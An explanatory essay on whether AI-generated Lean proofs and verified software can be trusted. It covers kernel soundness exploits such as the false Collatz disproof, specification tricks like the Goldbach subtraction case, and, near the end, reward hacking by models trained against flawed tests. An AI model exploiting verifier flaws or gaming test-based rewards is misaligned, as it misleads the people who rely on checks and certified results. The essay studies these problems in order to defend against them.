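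A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026 shows why the check marks aren't enough. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug that turned up while the security company Trail of Bits was trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean can run compiled code during a proof to save time, but its compiled code for extracting a piece of text didn't always match its logical definition of that operation. When the starting position was extremely large, the definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the whole original. This made it possible to prove that an empty text equalled a non-empty one. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from that contradiction, and blue check marks appeared beside the proof.

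The kernel had recorded the compiled result as an extra axiom, so it was not at fault. Printing the list of axioms would have shown a fourth entry beside Lean's three standard ones. The Lean Language Reference warns that external checkers can't check such proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler, so anyone who needs external checking has to avoid compiled code.

Comparator offers the most protection. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file, leaves the proof blank and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator then builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do. It exports the proof as plain data and takes that data out of the sandbox, so the untrusted code never runs alongside the final check. It then replays the proof through the kernel and confirms that the theorem matches the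 one in the challenge file. No kernel can check whether the challenge file expresses what people meant.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance. It contained no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different language, Rust, also accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers proposed a repair within an hour, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's creator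 and chief architect.

The bug was in the code for nested inductive types. People define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list. In a nested type, members contain structures of other members, such as a family tree made of a person and a list of smaller family trees. The kernel translates a nested type into a simpler one. If the type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the translation dropped the parameter before the kernel had checked it. A malformed expression in that position went unchecked, and the disproof derived False from it.

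Nanoda did check that position, but its old version had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a type name in a different kind of expression. Both programs accepted the disproof because the expression that Lean's kernel never checked was also one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. The developers fixed the kernel by making it check the dropped parameters, then added a test that those parameters behave as parameters.

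Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that models able to find the kernel bug had only just become available. Either way, an attacker can learn from a published repair how to fool anyone who hasn't installed it.

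The strongest of the four levels would not have helped by itself. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the note that accompanied the repair, acknowledges that someone could exploit the bug even through comparator. The malformed expression was part of the proof data, so it was exported too and reached the same faulty kernel.

Lean's elaborator would have rejected the expression. The disproof bypassed it using metaprogramming (Lean code that generates other Lean code), which can send expressions directly to the kernel. Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming to close this route. De Moura called the idea misguided, because an attacker can also write the stored proof files directly or tamper with memory. The principle behind his answer is sound, because if the kernel relied on the elaborator to reject bad expressions, the elaborator would be part of the trusted base, and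 it is far larger than the kernel.

The disproof doesn't seem to have fooled experts for long. A comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a wager between two formal-methods specialists on the forum LessWrong, recalls that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could find the cheat. The comment adds that Kumar used it to help launch a company whose products rely on a different proof checker, so it served as a demonstration. A disproof of a famous conjecture was bound to attract scrutiny, but the same trick would have worked for an obscure lemma that nobody planned to read.

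### A summer of kernel bugs

Kumar's bug was one of several. Six days before it was repaired, Lean's developers had released a fix for another flaw, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. This flaw let through expressions containing an undefined variable. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that an attack needed malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, where such code already had cruder ways to cheat. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so its users were safe from this attack.

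After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes, all of which the Lean team fixed. De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, about a hunt for soundness bugs. The Lean Language Reference describes one false proof that both nanoda and the official kernel accepted, although the developers believe that lean4lean, another independent kernel, does not have the bug.

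OpenAI's internal models also helped Selsam find a subtler flaw. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions have the same value, and to save time it grouped expressions it had found equal. If it had matched a with b, and b with c, it treated a and c as equal too. But the kernel's test is incomplete and sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions, so it might have failed on a and c if it had compared them directly. The result therefore depended on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier, and a carefully prepared input used this discrepancy to derive False. The developers replaced the groups with a plain record of each pair.

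Incompleteness normally means only that a verifier rejects some good work, but here it became dangerous because another part of the kernel relied on getting the same answer every time. Experts reading the two pieces of code separately could understandably miss that.

Breitner reports that other checkers for Lean and other proof assistants also had a short spike of bugs. Rocq, an older system whose logic resembles Lean's, has had several soundness bugs in the kernel code for recursive functions.

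This shows that AI can find kernel bugs when asked, but it is less clear whether AI will exploit them unasked. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try to exploit one, only publicity stunts that made it look as if one had. One of the two bettors, who signs as Max, notes that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI found all its bugs on purpose or came across some while a model was cheating in training. A Lean developer sees published proofs and bug reports but not a laboratory's training runs, so Breitner's observation can't settle whether agents do this.

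### Is a second checker worth having?

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, questioned the whole strategy of checking proofs twice. Lawrence Paulson, who has long worked on the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and nanoda had just failed to catch the one Gopinathan reported. Keeping complete proofs for a second checker also takes a lot of memory, which Paulson considers wasteful if that checker fails too.

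Paulson prefers a design that Robin Milner developed about half a century ago. The programming language has a special type for theorems, and only the kernel's functions can create values of that type. Each function carries out one rule of inference. Any value of this type must therefore have come from the rules, so the system does not need to store its proof.

Paulson also thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. In set theory or simple type theory, people can use a few axioms to construct features such as recursive functions and data structures outside the kernel. The work is tedious, but a mistake in it can't produce a contradiction. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel instead, and that is where the Collatz bug was. For users who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with small kernels, or Candle, a formally verified version of HOL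 Light. Paulson acknowledges that older systems can have bugs too, and mentions some in Isabelle.

De Moura draws the opposite conclusion from the same case. The false disproof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and a current copy of nanoda did not have the second bug. Stored proofs also let a kernel run in its own process, isolated from whatever produced the proof. The bugs for which the developers or finders have named an effective check give some idea of who is right.

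| Flaw | Who found it | What stops the false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Variable with nothing to define it | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| Unchecked parameter in a nested type | Kumar, with AI assistance | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Further mistakes in the kernel | Selsam, with an OpenAI model | Nanoda |
| Flaw that nanoda also missed | Not named | Probably lean4lean |
| Compiled code that disagrees with the logic | Ilunga, with GPT-5.6 | The list of axioms |

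Paulson's remark about independent checkers was out of date within two days, because de Moura reported on 1 August that nanoda had caught every kernel mistake Selsam found. But people were looking for those bugs, and there is still no known case in which a second checker exposed a false theorem that mathematicians had accepted. The flaw in the table's fourth row also shows that two kernels can fail together.

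An attacker who faces several kernels has to find a single proof that defeats all of them, which is much harder than defeating one, but copied code makes it easier. Lean4lean had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of that kernel's. Nanoda's code for the same check was correct.

Paulson has the better argument about the size of the kernel. Breitner thinks critics exaggerate the doubts about the theory of nested types, but agrees that the code for them involves intricate bookkeeping where mistakes are more likely. Lean's developers have since moved partway toward Paulson's position. Breitner wrote a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the result behaves correctly, and the team is simplifying the logic that a kernel has to implement. The stored proofs that Paulson considers a needless burden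 have been useful here, because they let people recheck existing work with any new kernel.

### A kernel that comes with a proof

Adding checkers makes an attack harder, but only a proof about a checker covers every input. In October 2026, Lean began to ship with con-leche, a checker that has such a proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes it as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

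Breitner had begun on 30 July with a different plan, a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. Every accepted Lean proof would then come with a second proof that the first was right. After a few weeks this checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the extra work made it too slow. Con-leche avoids that work because it has a single proof that covers all inputs. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight parallel threads, and it executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

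The theorem about con-leche is that any collection of definitions and proofs it accepts has a model in set theory. The model interprets every type as a set and every proof as a member of the set for the statement it proves. It interprets False as the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche never accepts a proof of False.

This theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. No proof in Lean could therefore show unconditionally that Lean's full logic is safe. Few mathematicians will worry about this, since a contradiction in the set theory would matter far more than a bug in Lean.

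The second assumption is more awkward. People built con-leche because they had found bugs in the official Lean kernel, but that same kernel checked con-leche's proof. In principle, a faulty consistency proof could have exploited one of those bugs. To guard against this, people can also run the proof through the other kernels and read the theorem's statement themselves. An exploit would then have to get past every kernel and the experts who supervised the work.

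Compilers and runtimes are a third concern. The theorem describes con-leche as a mathematical object, but users run machine code that Lean's compiler produces. That code relies on a runtime to manage memory and large numbers. A mistake in the compiler or runtime could make a correct program give a wrong verdict. The text-extraction bug that Ilunga reported was in this runtime and was partly a memory-safety problem.

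To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The result, con-ron, has a different compiler and runtime, so the two versions are very unlikely to share a low-level bug. A new command, `lake check`, exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox. Its "paranoid" mode uses the official kernel, a copy of that kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory, and four other checkers: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron.

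Mathematicians started using con-leche almost at once. In November, Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and people rushed to check it with con-leche.

### Trusting the repairs

Six days before de Moura announced the verified kernels, the mathematician Thomas Hales published an assessment of Lean's reliability on Terence Tao's blog. Hales had led the project to formalise a proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres, which took about 20 years of human work and some 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September Anthropic's models formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines.

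Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability. The known translations between type theory and set theory reassure Hales about Lean's logic, but Hales worries about the software and who maintains it. According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the post, Hales asks how anyone could show that the AI models that scanned the kernel for bugs had not left hidden flaws or a back door in it.

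A consistency proof answers this question for con-leche's algorithm, because the proof holds no matter who wrote the program or what they intended. The official kernel's C++ code has no such proof. The closest substitute will be the verification of lean4lean, which follows the official kernel closely. De Moura expected that work to take a few more months. Con-leche's proof also doesn't rule out a back door in the compiler, though an attacker would need matching back doors in the Lean and Rust compilers to fool both con-leche and con-ron.

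The two bettors on LessWrong disagree about whether people would notice a successful attack. They have staked $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from two or more experienced Lean users. Max expects this to happen because training often teaches models to cheat and attackers only need one flaw. Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects AI systems to cheat but thinks experts will catch them. Comparator's exported file contains no code that can run, so experts can safely examine a suspicious proof in many ways. For example, when someone tries to write out the malformed type from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, the elaborator reports an error.

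Thomas's argument is convincing for proofs of manageable size. Thomas worries about an exploit inside a very large proof, since language models can easily write 100 million lines. The bet also covers proofs whose statements are subtly wrong, so Max could win without any bug in the kernel.

The size of formal proofs is already a practical obstacle to checking them. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, recounts that Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory before Buzzard could confirm that the code compiled. At least one project has passed 50 million lines, and de Moura has seen proposals for libraries of more than a billion. De Moura acknowledges that the current way of running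 external kernels does not scale that far, and wants more compact export files and checkers that recheck only what has changed.

Somebody also has to run the checks. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. As of 12 November, Buzzard had no reason to believe that any of that code would fail, but for many of the papers nobody had yet run all the tests needed to confirm that the code passes.

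## Does the formal statement say what people meant?

A proof checker with no bugs can still certify the wrong claim. It confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody first has to translate the claim from ordinary language into that statement, a step called formalisation. The checker has no access to the original claim, so it cannot detect a mistranslation.

On the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. For all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n\ge 3$,

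$$a^n+b^n\neq c^n .$$

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake does little harm, because a sound kernel will never accept a proof of the statement, and anyone who tries to write one will soon find the counterexample.

A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made one on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number $n$ from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes $p$ and $q$, as 20 is the sum of 7 and 13. Karazoupis replaced the condition $p+q=n$ with, in effect,

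$$(p+q)-n=0 .$$

In ordinary arithmetic the two conditions mean the same thing. But Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $6-20$ is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the new condition for every even number from 6 upwards, and the proof only has to name them. The statement as written is true, and all six kernel checks on a public version of comparator correctly accepted the proof. Of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis tested, 3 and 3 add up only to 6.

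Language models make similar mistakes without anyone asking them to. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI translator the deliberately wrong step that if $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=51$ (the right answer is 45). The translator declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the wrong step became provable. In another study the paper cites, 89.5% of an AI agent's Lean translations of graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful.

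### The Lean code released with OpenAI's papers

Buzzard lists four questions to ask about a Lean project, especially one written by AI. The first is whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, and the second is whether the code compiles.

Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. For around 38 of them, about 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers this result impressive, but it is not the conjecture.

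OpenAI said only that the code went with the papers, not that it proved the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished. The 38 cases are therefore not failed checks or broken promises. But a reader learns very little from the fact that a paper comes with Lean code until someone has read the formal statement.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements quickly, but the comparison takes much longer when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. One recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

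The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

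This is real evidence, because many mistakes would have made the theorem false. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, and nobody could prove the list complete. But the evidence doesn't rule out a definition loose enough to let in extra groups, because such a definition would make the theorem easier to prove, as the change to Goldbach's conjecture did.

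### A short text that few people can check

OpenAI had released an earlier set of ten results in August, all with Lean proofs. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much of that release a person would have to read to know what it proved. The proofs took up 20.6 MB, while the statements, which OpenAI had put in separate files, took up 55.6 KB, or about 0.26% of the total.

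The separate files greatly reduced the amount of reading, but what remained was difficult. The 38 theorem statements used 218 definitions that OpenAI's model had written itself instead of taking from Mathlib. The statement about the closest vector problem, which concerns grids of points and matters for cryptography, came with 40 new definitions, including those of a Turing machine and NP. If the definition of NP is wrong, a theorem that uses it doesn't establish how hard the problem is. Someone has to compare each definition with its standard meaning, and OpenAI's records list AI agents as the reviewers of the whole release.

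One of the ten results was a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns how much of a group's structure survives in a certain algebra built from it. Within a day a critic objected that the groups in the construction lacked a property that the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted this critique, in which other people also found an apparent mistake and signs of machine writing. After four weeks nobody had settled the matter. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right specialist could read the 223-line formal statement in an afternoon, although certifying its definitions could take days. As far as they could tell, no such specialist had publicly said what the statement meant.

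Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with OpenAI's disproof in May of Paul Erdős's conjecture about points at unit distance. Five mathematicians published a shorter version of that proof, which they had checked themselves, on the day of the announcement. Two cases can't show that a shortage of experts caused the difference, since the problems were also very different. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that their sample is small and that file size is a crude measure of reading effort.

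They also argue that no machine could ever take over this reading, because of a regress they trace to a 1988 article by the philosopher James Fetzer. Before a machine can check whether a formal statement matches an informal question, someone must write the question formally, and then someone must check whether that new version matches the question, which is the original problem again. So at some point a person has to judge whether a piece of formal text means what people meant.

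The regress shows that some human judgement must remain, but not how much. Judging one line of familiar notation is far easier than judging 40 new definitions, and a machine can help bring the second task closer to the first.

### Is faithful translation harder than any computation?

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes the stronger claim that translating mathematics faithfully is harder than any computational problem. Its argument uses a textbook that defines a number without checking that the number exists.

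Suppose the book gives a polynomial $p$ with whole-number coefficients and defines $n_0$ as the smallest natural number $n$ for which

$$p(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)=0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1,\dots,x_k$. It then defines $r=1/(n_0+1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2=r^2+2r+1$. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if $n_0$ exists. If every $n$ has a solution, there is no such number, and Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator must then refuse to translate the remark.

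To know when to refuse, the translator has to decide whether some $n$ has no solution. For a single $n$, this is as hard as the halting problem, because a computer can search for a solution, but if there isn't one, the search may never end. Even a machine that could settle any single $n$ would still have infinitely many values to try. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a general way to tell whether such equations have solutions. Bastounis and colleagues use work on it to show that even a translator that could solve the halting problem could not decide, for every polynomial, whether some $n$ has no solution. A more general version of the result puts the problem above every level of a standard ranking of undecidable problems.

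Trying translations until Lean accepts one doesn't help either. If $p$ is $x_1+x_2-n$, every $n$ has the solution $x_1=n$, $x_2=0$, so $n_0$ doesn't exist. But Lean's usual operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for an empty set. A translation that uses it gets $n_0=0$ and $r=1$, and Lean accepts the algebra.

The theorem is correct, but the slogan overstates its practical consequences. Like Rice's theorem, it rules out a single procedure that is right about every possible text. It doesn't stop anyone from translating a particular paper faithfully, and human translators face the same limit. The result also depends on requiring the translator to decide whether the text makes sense. A translator could instead write "assuming that $n_0$ exists" and leave the assumption visible for somebody else to prove. That would be sound but less complete, because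 some translations would include assumptions that nobody manages to prove.

Ordinary failures are better evidence that translation is hard today. Bastounis and colleagues describe one at Meta, which announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book were formalised. A Lean user who went through the formalised statements could not find one without a fatal error. The project included checks for faithfulness, but other AI systems did most of them.

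### OpenAI's two Navier–Stokes proofs

In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof, and Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ.

Their first example is a lemma that limits the size of a function $N^{-1}F$, which solves an equation with $F$ as its input. For every whole number $m\ge 0$, the two versions are

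$$\text{written: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}},\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}} .$$

The left-hand side measures the solution and its first $m$ derivatives. According to the paper, bounding it takes $m+4$ derivatives of $F$, but the Lean code uses $m+5$. The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about $F$, so it doesn't confirm the paper's inequality. The second example is a bound on the effect of pressure, where the Lean version contains an extra quantity and reaches the bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues worked through both examples in detail, and when they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for differences, it listed the same ones.

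None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They make no claim about whether the written proof is right, but they argue that the Lean proof can't show that it is, because a Lean proof of the same theorem may take a different route.

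They show how this happens with a much smaller example. The polynomial $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge -1$. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for the argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so it did not formalise the wrong argument it had been given.

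OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly. In its defence, the description of its code that Bastounis and colleagues quote refers to formalisations of the "results" in the paper, which is less than a line-by-line check of the argument. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) discusses the case and accepts that the Lean lemma is weaker than the written one. It treats comparing two arguments as substantially harder than comparing two statements.

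Whether the difference matters depends on what people want from the proof. Someone who only needs to know whether the equations can blow up can rely on the Lean theorem. But mathematicians often value a proof mainly for methods they can reuse, and someone who wants to reuse the paper's four-derivative inequality needs a separate check of it.

### Testing a specification for a program

Software specifications can be too weak in the same way as mathematical statements. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, describe a program that should return the larger of two numbers $a$ and $b$. A specification that requires only that the result be at least $a$ will accept the correct program, but also one that always returns $a$.

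Their test for such gaps is whether a prover can show that any value meeting the specification must equal the program's output. With $a=2$ and $b=5$, the weak specification allows 2, but the correct program returns 5, so the proof fails. If the prover can show this and also that the program's output meets the specification, then that output is the only value the specification allows. Zeng and colleagues call this the equivalence score.

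The test is useful because it needs no reference answer, and reference answers are unreliable. In one earlier collection of expert-written specifications, other researchers had found 10% to be wrong, and Zeng and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

But a program and a specification can match and both be wrong. If a language model misreads the request and writes both a program and a specification for returning the smaller number, the pair will pass the equivalence test. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step that translates the specification back into ordinary language for the user to confirm, though in their experiments a language model took the user's place. The equivalence test can also be too strict. A route planner may return any one of several equally short routes, and a specification that rightly allows all of them would fail because it doesn't fix a single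 output.

People often verify large existing systems by proving things about a simplified model of the program, which adds another translation. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a company that sells formal verification, describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored close to 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

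Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a model mechanically, by fixed rules, because a single proof or correction of the rules then covers every program. An easier check is to run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results.

### The dispute over Cryspen's cryptography

A public dispute in February 2026 showed these problems in software that people rely on. Cryspen maintains libcrux, a cryptographic library with formally verified parts. On 5 February, the consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) criticised Cryspen for promising "the highest level of assurance" and published five new vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. It also complained that Cryspen had fixed, without telling the public, an earlier bug that produced wrong outputs on some platforms.

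Cryspen replied a week later. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that the recent bugs were in other code, such as a fallback for certain processors. No one had found a bug in the verified code. Bhargavan also said that Cryspen was revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely, and that verified libraries need testing and manual review as much as any others. The developers of HACL*, an older verified library, had twice found mistakes in its specifications during nine years of use.

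The critics answered the same day with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*. Two of the three bugs were in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM multiplies a small number $x$ by 3,329, divides by $2^d$ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round this way, a program adds half the divisor before dividing and then drops the remainder:

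$$\text{standard: } \left\lfloor\frac{3329x+2^{d-1}}{2^d}\right\rfloor,\qquad \text{specification: } \left\lfloor\frac{3329x+1664}{2^d}\right\rfloor .$$

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It belongs in the reverse operation, which divides by 3,329, and someone had apparently copied it from there. For $d=4$ and $x=0$, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 104. The program itself was correct, so it could not be proved to meet this specification, and trying to finish the proof would have exposed the mistake. But the build settings made the prover accept that part without checking it.

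The third bug was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified, but the build skipped the module's proofs by default because they were slow, and Symbolic Software found no automatic process that ran them.

Both sides were partly right. In the two specification bugs, Bhargavan's statement holds for the program, because the code people ran behaved correctly. It doesn't hold for the specifications and proofs, which are the basis for calling code verified. Cryspen had also listed as verified some work that its tools had not checked, and the general limits of formal verification don't excuse that. But Bhargavan was right that most of the practical danger came from unverified code. In *Verification Theatre*, Symbolic Software's fuller account, Kobeissi (2026) eventually counted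 thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

The two companies also disagreed about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and later adopted them, while Bhargavan asked reviewers to be constructive and patient. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but he also found that the two projects differed greatly in how well they documented their limits and whether they ran their proofs automatically.

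### How to make a statement easier to trust

A formal statement is easiest to check against its intended meaning when it is short and uses familiar definitions. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17.4 million lines, but nobody has to read them to learn what they prove. *ProofVMM* (2026), a guide to auditing Lean proofs, explains that people used comparator and con-leche to confirm that the final statement matches Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. Experts review Mathlib's definitions and many projects use them, so someone is more likely to notice a mistake in them than in a definition written for a single proof.

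Kallel and El Louadi therefore recommend using library definitions wherever they exist. The ones needed for the Hodge conjecture don't exist yet, and the best remedy is to have experts add them to Mathlib, which takes time. A statement can still mislead when its definitions are familiar. The misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture used only Lean's standard arithmetic and primes, and it was misleading because of how it combined them.

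It also helps to settle the statement before anyone tries to prove it. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which the AI prover can change its proof but not the reviewed statements or definitions. If a statement turns out to be wrong, it goes back for correction and another review. This stops the prover from weakening a claim it can't prove. The proposal hasn't yet been tried on real formalisation work.

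Another safeguard is for two people to formalise the same claim separately and then prove that their versions are equivalent. This would work well for the misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, because that version is already proved. Proving it equivalent to a faithful version would therefore mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, and the attempt would get stuck.

The method needs more care once both statements have proofs. Any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, even Fermat's Last Theorem and $2+2=4$, because someone can prove each one without using the other. *SemantEq* (2026) therefore examines the equivalence proof itself. It requires every part of the proof to use the statement it starts from, and limits which other facts the proof may use.

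Two versions can still agree because their writers made the same mistake, such as forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0. This is a particular risk when language models write both. *M2F* (2026) describes a system for translating textbooks and papers. It uses models to sort statements for review but relies on a human expert to approve each theorem it evaluates, because models may fail in the same ways.

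Testing concrete cases can catch mistakes that two similar readers would both miss. For $n=20$, the Goldbach proof gives the primes 3 and 3, which don't add up to 20. Putting zero into the ML-KEM specification would have revealed the wrong constant just as quickly. Neither test requires reading the proof, but someone has to know the right answer.

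## What happens to a verifier when models are trained against it?

When a verifier's verdicts serve as rewards, the model learns from the verifier's mistakes as readily as from its correct decisions. A common training algorithm compares each attempt's score $r_i$ with the scores $r$ of all the attempts at the same task:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)} .$$

The algorithm makes an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task it can't solve, and one of them passes because of a flaw in the tests. That attempt gets an $A_i$ of about 2.6, and the other seven get about −0.4. These values would be the same if the passing attempt had found a real solution.

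Even rare cheating matters, because repeated training can make it common. Suppose a model cheats in one attempt out of 1,000, cheating always passes the verifier, and honest attempts pass 40% of the time. An audit of 300 outputs has only a 26% chance of including a cheat. Now suppose the developers repeatedly keep the outputs that pass and retrain the model to match their mix of cheating and honest attempts. Each round multiplies the ratio of cheating to honest attempts by $1/0.4=2.5$. If the honest pass rate doesn't change, cheating makes up about 60% of attempts after eight rounds. Reward hacking spreads fastest on tasks that the model finds hard. If honest attempts passed 95% of the time, eight rounds would raise cheating only to about 0.15%.

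In the learning theory described earlier, a verifier could improve against a generator that reacted to it because an expert pointed out each of its mistakes. In ordinary training nobody corrects the verifier, so the model keeps earning rewards each time the verifier repeats the same false acceptance.

### Three demands on a reward

*The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team builds rewards for coding agents. The team judges a reward by three criteria. A reward is scalable if it takes few enough resources to use throughout training, faithful to the extent that it reflects the user's intention, and robust if it stays accurate on unusual inputs and as the model gets better at exploiting mistakes.

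The team argues that existing methods usually have only two of three properties: scalability, faithfulness to what users want, and robustness. Automatic tests are scalable and relatively robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges are scalable and can account for more of what users want, but a model can learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them. This classification is rough, and the team's own results show that tests can be less robust than it suggests. In one experiment, a model trained on tests alone used suspicious shortcuts in 38% of its runs.

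### Do the tests match the task?

The Qwen Team builds training tasks from software fixes published on GitHub, many of which come with tests. A program restores the broken version of the software, then confirms that the tests fail on it and pass on the fixed version. This shows that the tests can distinguish one wrong program from one correct program, but not that they match the instructions the agent will receive.

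Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to a private conversation that the agent couldn't read. Some tests checked something unrelated to the request, or required the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake from the original repair. An agent that followed the instructions correctly would fail such tests, so training on them would discourage correct work.

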